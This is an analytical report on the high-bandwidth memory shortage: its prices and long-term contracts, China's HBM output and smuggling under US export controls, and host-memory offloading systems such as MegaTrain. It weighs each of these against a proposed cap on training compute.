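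The spot price of $58 per gigabyte is based on a 36 GB stack of HBM3E offered for $2,100. That offer price comes from MegaGrid Supply, a memory research firm, although some Chinese news sites presented it alongside Korean trade data. The contract price for the same stack was 500,000 to 700,000 won, or about $370 to $510. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) traces the comparison to a report in the *Seoul Economic Daily*. A 16-die stack of HBM4 reportedly cost $3,500 on the spot market, which is $55 per gigabyte if it holds 64 GB and $73 if it holds 48 GB. Since makers sell most HBM under contract, the spot market is probably small, and a buyer who needed thousands of stacks might not find them even at these prices.

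The Korean trade data in the same report show a smaller increase. From May to July, exports of DRAM for AI chips fell 13 percent in units but rose 18.5 percent in value, so the average price per unit rose 37 percent. These figures include low-power DRAM as well as HBM. According to 서울신문's *HBM 수출단가, 5개월 만에 내렸다* (2026), the average export price of HBM alone rose from March to July, then fell 3.6 percent in August. Some observers took the fall as a sign of growing supply, but one month is weak evidence, especially since the mix of HBM generations changes from month to month.

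### Long-term contracts and the late buyer

Large customers have responded to the shortage by signing contracts for several years. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 of them, including the big cloud companies. The agreements typically run for five years, and the price follows the market within a range negotiated with each customer, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

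Samsung said with its second-quarter results that it would move up to 70 percent of its memory capacity to long-term agreements, according to *HBM 본궤도 오르고 장기계약 탄탄… 年 영업익 370조 넘본다* (박 and 박, 2026). Samsung has reportedly committed about that share through 2031, mainly to companies like Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

Both companies' own figures leave between 30 and 50 percent of their total memory capacity outside the long-term agreements, although the headline of The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes them as sold out until 2029. Much less HBM is available. Cantor's contacts said that buyers had already taken all of the HBM for 2027. 董's *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* reports that customers and makers had settled most of the 2027 volumes by early October but were still negotiating prices.

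The exact terms of long-term contracts are secret. *메모리 장기공급계약(LTA)에 해답이 있다* (김, 2026), an analysis from the Korean brokerage IBK Investment & Securities, describes them as very favorable to memory makers. The contracts reportedly set a minimum price, and customers pay partly in advance to secure their supply. In return, customers get some protection from rising prices. TrendForce says price ceilings now apply to about half of all DRAM purchases.

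A company that arrives late lacks this protection. It can wait for the next yearly negotiation, pay several times the contract price on the spot market, or make its own advance payment, which increases the money it needs to start. It also has to compete with established customers for any spare output, because even companies with long-term contracts are reportedly not getting everything they ordered.

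Most newcomers to AI training, however, would buy or rent finished chips, and Nvidia or another designer would already have bought the memory at contract prices. The spot price of HBM matters mainly to a company that wants to build its own AI chips. For everyone else, the shortage means higher chip prices and longer waits.

A capped training run also needs very little memory compared with what the industry makes. The 15 Rubins that could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days carry 4,320 GB of HBM. At this year's average price, $20 billion of quarterly sales buys about 1.4 billion GB, so the industry makes 4,320 GB in under half a minute. A newcomer's difficulty is getting a place in the queue for supply, which a cloud company with spare chips can solve immediately.

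### Shorter stacks for Rubin Ultra

The shortage has begun to change chip designs. Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, the chip that will follow Rubin. According to Cantor's contacts, Nvidia wants to ship about 15 million chips and cannot get enough HBM to put 12 dies in every stack. The same number of DRAM dies makes one and a half times as many 8-die stacks. Some investors instead took the possible change as a sign of weaker demand for HBM.

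TrendForce says that other chip designers are considering the same change, partly to reduce costs. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that memory in 8-die stacks will cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, because every stack needs its own base die, regardless of how much memory it holds. An 8-die stack would still be 20 to 27 percent cheaper than a 12-die stack made with dies of the same size.

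Shorter stacks would matter little for most training, because they can have the same bandwidth. But capacity was already close to limiting small clusters of fast chips. If today's Rubin had 8-die stacks, it would hold 192 GB instead of 288. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size, trained with up to 10^24 FLOP, would need 46 chips instead of 31 to hold its state, although 15 would be fast enough to finish in 90 days. Nvidia would have more chips to sell, but a developer would need more of them to start training a sparse model.

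### Shortage until 2030, or another glut

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It says the technical difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build factories limit supply. It expects demand to grow first from AI for businesses and consumers, and later from self-driving vehicles and robots. Cantor's contacts thought that demand could grow by 5 to 10 percentage points a year more than supply for a long time.

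A memory maker negotiating five-year contracts has an incentive to predict a long shortage. Investors seem less convinced that the shortage will last. When SK Hynix published its forecast in October, its shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak, a fall that Ganglani attributes to fears of a slowdown in AI spending. The Bank of Korea warned the same week that such a slowdown could leave South Korea's exports up to $100 billion below earlier forecasts.

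Earlier DRAM shortages ended in steep price falls. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit chip, which holds one gigabyte, fell from about $8 in September 2018 to under $3 a year later. It recovered to about $4 in 2021, then dropped to around $1.30 by September 2023. In each case makers expanded production when prices were high, and the new supply arrived as customers were using up their stocks. The current average of $15.20 is nearly twice the 2018 peak, so the incentive to expand is stronger than before.

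SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly for HBM4, and to start full operation of the first phase of its new Yongin site in 2027. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an earlier CSIS analysis, described SK Hynix's new factories as unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Samsung is reportedly considering converting a production line that makes processors for outside customers into a memory line, which would be faster than building a new factory.

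In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, more than six months sooner than it previously thought. That is about 22 percent a year, far above the 4 percent growth in shipments over the past year. Counterpoint also sees a risk of double ordering in servers, in which customers who fear a shortage order more than they need from several suppliers, then cancel the excess once supply improves. Makers that built factories to meet those orders would be left with unsold memory. CSIS's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies future overcapacity as a risk.

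Most forecasts fall between a quick collapse and the shortage through 2030 that SK Hynix expects. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, another Counterpoint report, expects 2028 to be the turning point. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise or hold steady in every quarter of 2027. The forecast increase is 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter but only 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Together, TrendForce's quarterly ranges would leave prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. The article adds that Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

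Long-term contracts are the main reason to think the next fall in prices could be slower than earlier ones. The contracts include minimum prices and advance payments, so customers cannot simply stop buying when the market weakens. But these contracts have not yet been through a downturn, and a maker might renegotiate with a large customer rather than lose it. Prices outside the contracts could still fall quickly, which would help late buyers most.

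A return to normal prices by 2028 or 2029 seems more likely than a shortage that lasts through 2030, but the outcome depends on AI spending, which nobody has forecast well. HBM could stay expensive after ordinary DRAM becomes cheap, since new factories do not solve problems with stacking yields or customer qualification.

### What a compute cap might do to prices

No government has capped training compute, so the effect of a cap on memory prices can only be inferred. A cap far below the size of current frontier runs would probably reduce demand for HBM, because companies would no longer need very large clusters to train their next models. Four chip designers buy nearly all HBM, and no other customers could make up for a large drop in their orders.

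How far demand would fall depends on what companies did with their chips instead. A cap limits the operations used to train one model but not the number of chips that serve it to users. Text generation needs more memory bandwidth per operation than pretraining does, so a shift from training to serving would reduce demand for HBM less than it reduced demand for arithmetic. But investors have paid for many of these chips because they expect much stronger models. If a cap ended that expectation, spending on chips for both training and serving could fall.

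Memory prices could fall a long way before makers lost money. SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter, so at the same volumes and costs its average price could drop by almost four-fifths before it made a loss. HBM's margin is probably lower, because it takes so many wafers. If HBM prices fell, makers would switch some HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, which would keep HBM from becoming very cheap until ordinary DRAM did too.

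The five-year contracts would slow the decline at first. Newcomers might benefit sooner from used chips, since a company that no longer needed its largest training clusters could sell or rent them out with the HBM already attached. Later, makers would cancel some of their planned factories and might spend less on developing new HBM generations. That could stop the price of HBM from falling further, but a much smaller industry could still easily supply training runs that each need a few thousand gigabytes.

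## China's AI chips after the 2024 export controls on HBM

Since the end of 2024, US export controls have barred the three main HBM makers from selling it to Chinese companies. China's experience is the closest thing to a test of what happens when large developers lose access to those makers. Two years later, Chinese companies still make little HBM and pay smugglers several times the normal price for it. Even on pessimistic assumptions, China's domestic supply could support hundreds of training runs a year at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

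### What the rule restricts and what it leaves open

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters now need a license to send China any HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter. A stack covers roughly 100 square millimeters, so the threshold is about 200 GB/s per stack, a quarter of what an HBM3 stack delivers. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The bureau limited bandwidth per area rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

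The rule also applies to HBM made abroad with US technology, so it covers Samsung and SK Hynix. By default, officials deny licenses to Chinese companies and approve them for foreign companies with operations in China. An exception covers slower HBM, with bandwidth up to 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, about the level of HBM2. An American or allied company may ship this memory directly to a packaging plant if the finished product is not a restricted AI chip. If the plant is not American- or allied-owned, the exporter must also get the finished products back and count the HBM stacks in them.

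The rule does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate controls apply to finished AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. Grunewald and Akula describe the scheme and cite SemiAnalysis's judgment that it had stopped.

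They also find gaps in the controls on manufacturing equipment. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China older lithography machines, which print the circuits on a wafer. Chinese factories can make finer circuits with these machines by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and causes more defects. The rule also leaves out equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps and allows thinner stacks. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is not on the main US trade blacklist, partly because Japan lobbied on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron.

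### The stockpile and the smugglers

Exporters had until December 31, 2024, to comply with the HBM controls, four weeks after the controls took effect. In that month, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million over nine months while US officials were signaling that controls would come.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's main AI chip in 2025, uses eight HBM stacks. Thirteen million stacks would supply 1.6 million chips, the figure Grunewald and Akula give, if every chip worked after packaging. At the 70 percent yield they use elsewhere, the stockpile would supply about 1.1 million. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the stockpile is left.

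Some buyers have turned to smugglers. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its chips, and that smugglers bring it in through Hong Kong and on decoy processors. If so, the use of decoy processors, which SemiAnalysis thought had ended, has either continued or resumed. A broker in Shenzhen quoted about $4,000. The unit is uncertain, but if the quote is for a 36 GB stack of HBM3E, it is nearly twice the spot price elsewhere and around eight to eleven times the contract price.

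### How much HBM China makes

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula estimated that Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. They assumed eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent packaging yield:

7,000,000 / 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

The result matches only if "dies" means finished stacks, because seven million single dies, stacked twelve high, would supply only about 51,000 chips. The paper calls its estimates highly uncertain.

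Later reports suggest that the estimate was too high. At the time, CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E, but only in small quantities. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and its HBM3E performed more like HBM3 in tests. In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

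Because of its low yields, CXMT must give up a lot of ordinary DRAM to make HBM. Matching the memory output of one ordinary DRAM wafer usually takes three to four HBM wafers. If that ratio reflects yields like SK Hynix's, CXMT would need 7 to 14. It could easily sell the ordinary DRAM instead. Li (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT*, reports that US technology companies are looking at CXMT as an alternative supplier, since long-term contracts already cover about 80 percent of Samsung's planned memory output for 2027. CXMT is going ahead with HBM because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough of it. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

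Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025 and now ships it, but has not named the manufacturer. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites research notes that put Huawei's 2026 production target for one chip, the Ascend 950PR, at about 750,000. That is more chips than Grunewald and Akula expected all of China's HBM output to supply. Huawei may have an undisclosed domestic source, or it may be using stockpiled or smuggled dies. It may also miss the target.

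Huawei plans to present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers of silicon joined by hybrid bonding, the technique the US controls left out. Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so it cannot discard bad dies first. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59 percent of five-layer stacks would work. The conference paper may show that the design works, but it won't necessarily show that Huawei can produce it cheaply or in large numbers.

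### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The table compares three Ascend chips with three of Nvidia's. The 910C figures come from the CloudMatrix384 paper. The 950DT's capacity and speed come from the plans Huawei published in September 2025. The 950DT's bandwidth and the figures for the 960DT come from CFi.CN. "DT" stands for decode and training. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

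| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT | H100 | H200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity, GB | 128 | 144 | 288 | 80 | 141 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 4 | 9.6 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 752 (16-bit) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 17,600 |
| FLOP per byte | 235 (16-bit) | 250 | 208 | 591 | 412 | 917 |

The 960DT will have as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin and half the bandwidth, but only about a ninth of the 8-bit speed. Huawei is further behind Nvidia in arithmetic than in memory, so less of its chips' computing power sits idle waiting for data. In reinforcement learning, ignoring the key-value cache, a 950DT would become compute-bound when generating about 125 answers at once, compared with about 295 for an H100. Memory capacity is not a problem either, since DeepSeek-V3's model state would fit on 61 of Huawei's 950DTs, compared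 with 110 of the H800s that DeepSeek used.

The scarcity of HBM limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make more than how well each one performs. CFi.CN reports that Huawei will start supplying the 950DT in volume around the turn of the year, and that production capacity, rather than demand, is limiting sales. The report does not specify how much of that limit comes from memory and how much from processor dies.

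### The H200 as another source of HBM

Chinese companies can also get HBM inside finished Nvidia chips, if the US and Chinese governments allow it. President Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and the US eased its licensing policy in January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips...* (2026) reports that by May the US had approved the sale of that many Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers, though the records mark them as not shipped. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong.

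By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology and issues import licenses case by case. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside mainland China. Companies can still use chips in foreign data centers remotely.

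Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 to 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sold, or the report may be wrong. If the chips do exist, they contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, about half the domestic output that Grunewald and Akula expected for all of 2026, and Beijing has been willing to leave that memory in warehouses while Chinese chip designers pay smugglers for more.

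### From stacks to training runs

A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 810,000 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s. If 612,500 chips, Grunewald and Akula's figure, ran at that speed for a full year, they could complete about 6,600 such runs, or 66 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

The table also shows results under worse assumptions. Ascend chips might be half as fast as H800s, as the 950DT's 8-bit speed suggests. Output might also be much lower than estimated, and for this the table uses the 51,000 chips that 7 million single dies would supply.

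| Runs per year | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 612,500 chips at the H800's speed | 6,600 | 66 |
| 612,500 chips at half that speed | 3,300 | 33 |
| 51,000 chips at the H800's speed | 550 | 5.5 |
| 51,000 chips at half that speed | 280 | 2.8 |

A single training run capped at 10^24 FLOP needs very little of this memory. Finishing it in 90 days would take 375 chips at the H800's speed, or 750 at half that speed. Allowing for packaging losses, the 750 chips would need about 8,600 HBM stacks, or 0.12 percent of the 7 million. CXMT could be far behind SK Hynix in quality and volume and still supply such a run. The H100 uses HBM3, so CXMT's older memory would be good enough.

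The same 612,500 chips are a small number for a whole country's AI capacity. If each had the H100's memory bandwidth, together they would have about 3 percent of the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, and that total is growing fast. Chinese companies must also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A shortage of HBM could therefore keep China well behind in the number of users it can serve and in the size of its largest models trained without a cap, but not prevent it from doing one training run at MIRI's limit.

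At half speed, a 10^26 FLOP training run would need 75,000 chips, an eighth of the estimated annual output, for 90 days. On the low estimate, China's new chips could not finish a run of that size in that time. The controls could therefore restrict who trains at this scale, at least for a few years.

A large national supply of HBM doesn't guarantee that a newcomer can get any. If Huawei tells paying customers to find their own, a small firm will probably be among the last to get any. Buying 8,600 stacks at the broker's price would cost about $34 million, many times the roughly $1 million that MIRI expected a training run to cost. The firm would need that money upfront unless it could rent existing chips.

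### Will the bottleneck last?

Grunewald and Akula think HBM can remain a bottleneck if the US tightens its controls. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but after that it will probably have trouble expanding production or developing newer generations. They want the US to blacklist CXMT, restrict hybrid-bonding equipment, and press the Netherlands to stop servicing the lithography machines already in China. By July 2026, Samsung was selling HBM4 and sending out samples of its successor, while CXMT had not yet begun regular production of the older HBM3E.

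But these controls depend on politics. The US reportedly considered blacklisting CXMT in 2025 but dropped the idea during trade talks with China. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

The opposing argument is that the controls give Chinese manufacturers customers they could not otherwise win. If Huawei could still buy HBM from Samsung, it would have little reason to pay more for CXMT's slower memory. Because it cannot, it has to help build a domestic supply, and CXMT can learn by producing HBM that would not sell in an open market. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is also working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports further protect this market.

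The controls probably sped up China's work on HBM, but they did not start it. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that China has sought a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, and CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. CXMT's low yields leave room for rapid growth. If it raised them from 25 to 50 percent, it would double its output without using more wafers. Chinese HBM production could therefore grow several-fold by 2028 even if the technology stayed a generation or more behind. That would probably still not meet demand from Chinese AI companies, especially if demand keeps growing at its current pace.

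## MegaTrain: keeping the model in ordinary server memory

A developer who cannot get enough HBM can keep most of a model in host memory, the ordinary DRAM attached to a server's main processor. MegaTrain, a system that researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Lehigh University released in April 2026, keeps the entire model state there and sends the AI chip one layer at a time. Yuan and colleagues used it to train a model with 120 billion parameters on a single H200, whose 141 GB of HBM could hold only about a tenth of the model state. With this method, memory capacity hardly limits how few chips a run can use. But a capped pretraining run still needs hundreds of today's chips to do the arithmetic, and ordinary DRAM has become expensive too.

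### One training step

MegaTrain builds on ZeRO-Offload, a 2021 system that moved the optimizer's values to host memory and had the main processor update the weights. Its successor ZeRO-Infinity could also use solid-state drives. These systems treat host memory as overflow space for whatever does not fit on the chip. In MegaTrain, host memory is the model's permanent home, and a training step goes as follows:

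1. The server sends the first layer's weights to the chip. While the chip computes on them, the second layer's weights arrive in another buffer. The chip then discards the first layer's weights and reuses the space for the third layer. It keeps activations only at intervals of several layers.
2. In the backward pass, the chip works through blocks of layers in reverse. It receives each block's weights again to recompute the missing activations, then a third time to compute the gradients.
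3. The chip sends each layer's gradients back to host memory as soon as they are ready.
4. The main processor updates that layer's weights with Adam while the chip works on the next one.

The main processor is far slower than the AI chip, but the Adam update takes only a few operations per weight. Sending Adam's two averages to the chip and back would add 16 bytes of traffic per weight, which would take longer than doing the update on the main processor.

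### How large the batch must be

The AI chip never has to wait if each layer's weights arrive before it has finished computing on the previous layer. Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, which describes an earlier version of the same system, write this condition as:

size of a layer in bytes / link bandwidth ≤ computing time of the neighboring layer

The transfer takes the same time however many tokens the chip processes, but the computing time grows with each token. With a large enough batch, the chip is still computing when the transfer finishes, so the transfer adds no delay.

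Each of the 80 layers in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example has about 875 million weights, which take up 1.75 GB in 16 bits. Most servers connect their chips to the main processor through PCIe, a standard link. Its fourth generation delivers about 26 GB/s in practice, so sending one layer to the chip takes 67 milliseconds. At 250 trillion FLOP/s, the chip takes 7 microseconds per token to run the forward pass through that layer, so it must process about 9,600 tokens at once to stay busy. With a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, it would be idle almost 80 percent of the time.

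This is the roofline rule with the PCIe link in place of HBM. A faster link lowers the number of tokens needed. Nvidia's GH200 joins an H100-type chip with 96 GB of HBM to a main processor with 480 GB of low-power DRAM, over a link that carries about 450 GB/s in each direction. At that rate, about 560 tokens are enough.

MegaTrain still uses a lot of HBM, because large batches produce large activations. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a GH200, they processed about 160,000 tokens per step and used 74 GB of the chip's HBM. The layer buffers take up little of this, and the space reserved for these buffers stayed at 3.83 GB in a test with models of 28 to 180 layers.

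### What the tests showed

On the GH200, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 264 trillion FLOP/s, 1.84 times the speed of ZeRO-3 offloading, a later method related to ZeRO-Offload. It stayed above 250 trillion FLOP/s with a 32-billion-parameter model, where ZeRO-3 ran out of memory. In a similar test, removing the second buffer reduced MegaTrain's speed from 266 trillion to 183 trillion FLOP/s.

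A speed of 250 trillion FLOP/s is about a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak. The runs by DeepSeek and by Korthikanti and colleagues, which kept the model in HBM, reached 39 and 54 percent of peak. Offloading has no advantage when a model is small enough to fit on the chip. In a test of a model with only four narrow layers, PyTorch's standard training method, FSDP, reached 501 trillion FLOP/s and MegaTrain reached 406 trillion.

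The 120-billion-parameter test used an H200 server with 1.5 TB of host memory. At the paper's minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, the state takes 1.44 TB, so the model was about as large as the server could hold. But the memory measurements are hard to reconcile with that minimum. On the GH200, the larger models used about 10 bytes per parameter, perhaps because the main processor uses each layer's gradients as they arrive instead of storing them all. On two graphics cards, a 14-billion-parameter model used about 7 bytes per parameter, less than the 8 that Adam's two 32-bit averages alone should need.

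Most of these tests involved fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset, and none involved pretraining a model from scratch. To check accuracy, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 276,500 math problems. The share of correct answers rose from 33 to 89 percent for the smaller model and from 38 to 93 percent for the larger one, nearly the same results as with the other systems.

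That matters because MegaTrain, despite "full precision" in the paper's title, stores its weights in 16 bits and leaves out the usual 32-bit copy. Rounding can erase small updates, and pretraining makes many more of these than a short fine-tuning run does. Adding the 32-bit copy would raise the 120-billion-parameter model's training state to 1.92 TB, more memory than the server had.

*Horizon-LM* offers little independent support because it comes from the same group and reports nearly identical results. A competing team's work provides a better check.

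### Offloading mixture-of-experts models

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, adapted offloading to mixture-of-experts models and compared their system with MegaTrain and ZeRO-Offload. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to stream because the chip has to receive every expert's weights but uses only a few experts for each token. The main test model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, so by the earlier calculation it needs about 12 times as many tokens per step as a dense model.

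OOM can distribute a layer's experts in two ways. It can send each chip only its share of the experts, so the chips must exchange tokens, or it can send every chip all of them, so each chip processes its own tokens. The second way takes more memory traffic but avoids the exchange. The first was usually faster with small batches and the second with large ones, so OOM runs short tests to choose between them.

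It also uses any spare HBM to keep some experts permanently on the chips. With 32 sequences of about 4,000 tokens on four H100s, this raised memory use from 11 to 65 GB per chip and cut the time per step from 8.5 to 5.0 seconds. Extra HBM therefore still speeds up an offloaded run, though less with larger batches, which need the space for activations.

On four H100s, OOM was 1.5 to 3.2 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload and 2.5 to 6.6 times as fast as MegaTrain. So MegaTrain was apparently slower than ZeRO-Offload, although its own developers had found it faster than ZeRO-3 offloading. The tests differ, since Yuan and colleagues designed MegaTrain for one chip and left a multi-chip version for later. Both teams also ran their competitors' software themselves. MegaTrain's advantage over older methods probably depends a lot on the model and the server.

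Yang and colleagues also trained a model with 122 billion parameters on four H100s. OOM used about 1.7 TB of host memory, while MegaTrain and ZeRO-Offload ran out of memory on the same server, which had about 2.2 TB. All the systems in this comparison kept 32-bit copies of the weights, which probably explains why MegaTrain failed at a model size it had previously handled with 1.5 TB.

Another system in the comparison, KTransformers-FineTune, leaves the experts in host memory and has the main processor do their matrix products. It was 26 to 63 times slower than OOM in the main tests. A server's main processor can store a large model and update its weights, but it is too slow to do the AI chip's arithmetic.

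### Offloading and the cap

At 250 trillion FLOP/s, one chip would take 127 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how many chips it would take to finish in 90 days at the speeds these teams measured. The OOM speeds are calculated from tokens per second and leave out attention.

| System and model | Chip | Memory on the chip | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Chips for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
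| MegaTrain, 32B dense | GH200 | 96 GB HBM | 250 | 510 |
| MegaTrain, 32B dense | A100 | 80 GB HBM | 114 | 1,130 |
| MegaTrain, 14B dense | RTX A6000 | 48 GB GDDR | 57 | 2,260 |
| MegaTrain, 14B dense | RTX 3090 | 24 GB GDDR | 30 | 4,260 |
| OOM, 122B sparse | H100 | 80 GB HBM | 160 | 790 |
| OOM, 35B sparse | RTX 4090 | 24 GB GDDR | 52 | 2,460 |

These numbers are optimistic because hundreds of chips would also have to exchange gradients. The speeds exclude recomputed operations, which might count toward the cap.

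A developer with 510 GH200s would have 49 TB of HBM, more than five times DeepSeek-V3's model state, so they would not need offloading and would do better without it. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 375 H800s would finish in the same time as the 510 GH200s with offloading. With today's chips, offloading mainly helps developers who have too few chips to reach the cap anyway.

Those people can still do useful work. In 90 days, one GH200 could train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning. That takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. If regulators counted only HBM toward the draft's memory limit for unmonitored clusters, the limit would also restrict model size less, since a small cluster could hold a very large model in host memory. But 16 chips running at 250 trillion FLOP/s each would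 take almost eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Offloading suits reinforcement learning better, at least for the chips that do the learning. Olmo 3 needed 64 learning chips for their memory, but they were idle three-quarters of the time, so perhaps 16 with offloading could have kept up. Offloading wouldn't help the chips that generate answers, because they must read all the weights again for every token. If the weights came over PCIe, a chip would have to generate thousands of answers at once to stay busy.

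Offloading could also help with pretraining on much faster chips. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size, trained up to the cap, would need 31 Rubins to hold its state in high-bandwidth memory but only 15 to finish in 90 days. Nvidia's racks have 1.5 TB of host memory for every two chips, so 16 Rubins would come with 12 TB, enough for the 8.7 TB state.

If Rubin's link to host memory were only as fast as the GH200's, each chip would have to process about 180,000 tokens per pass to hide the transfer of 8-bit weights. The stored layer inputs would take about 155 GB of its 288 GB of HBM. Sixteen chips would handle 2.8 million tokens per pass, far below the 63 million in DeepSeek's largest batches. In theory, offloading could therefore halve the number of chips needed to start such a run. Neither team has tested anything close to this scale, and handling the gradients of 671 billion parameters might overload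 the host memory.

### What host memory costs now

Yuan and colleagues write that host memory costs about a tenth as much per byte as HBM, but their table shows a smaller gap, with HBM at about $20 per gigabyte and server DRAM at $5 to $12. The $5 figure fits TrendForce's finding that HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025.

Memory prices have risen a great deal since then. According to GMT8Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026), a 64 GB server module cost $820 to $950 under contract in February, or $13 to $15 per gigabyte. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 58 to 63 percent in ordinary DRAM prices in the second quarter. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast a rise of 13 to 18 percent for server DRAM in the third quarter,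 and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM in the fourth. Compounded, these increases would bring the contract price to about $25 to $33 per gigabyte at the end of 2026.

| Dollars per gigabyte | HBM | Server DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| MegaTrain paper | about 20 | 5 to 12 |
| Contract, February 2026 | 13 to 14 (2026 average) | 13 to 15 |
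| Contract, late 2026 (estimate) | 13 to 14 (2026 average) | 25 to 33 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 24 to 44 for HBM4 | still rising |
| Spot | 58 (August, HBM3E) | 34 to 39 (February) |

At contract prices, server DRAM now appears to cost about twice as much per gigabyte as HBM. This estimate is rough because it combines three forecasts, and customers with long-term agreements probably pay less. The gap should narrow or close in 2027, when TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes.

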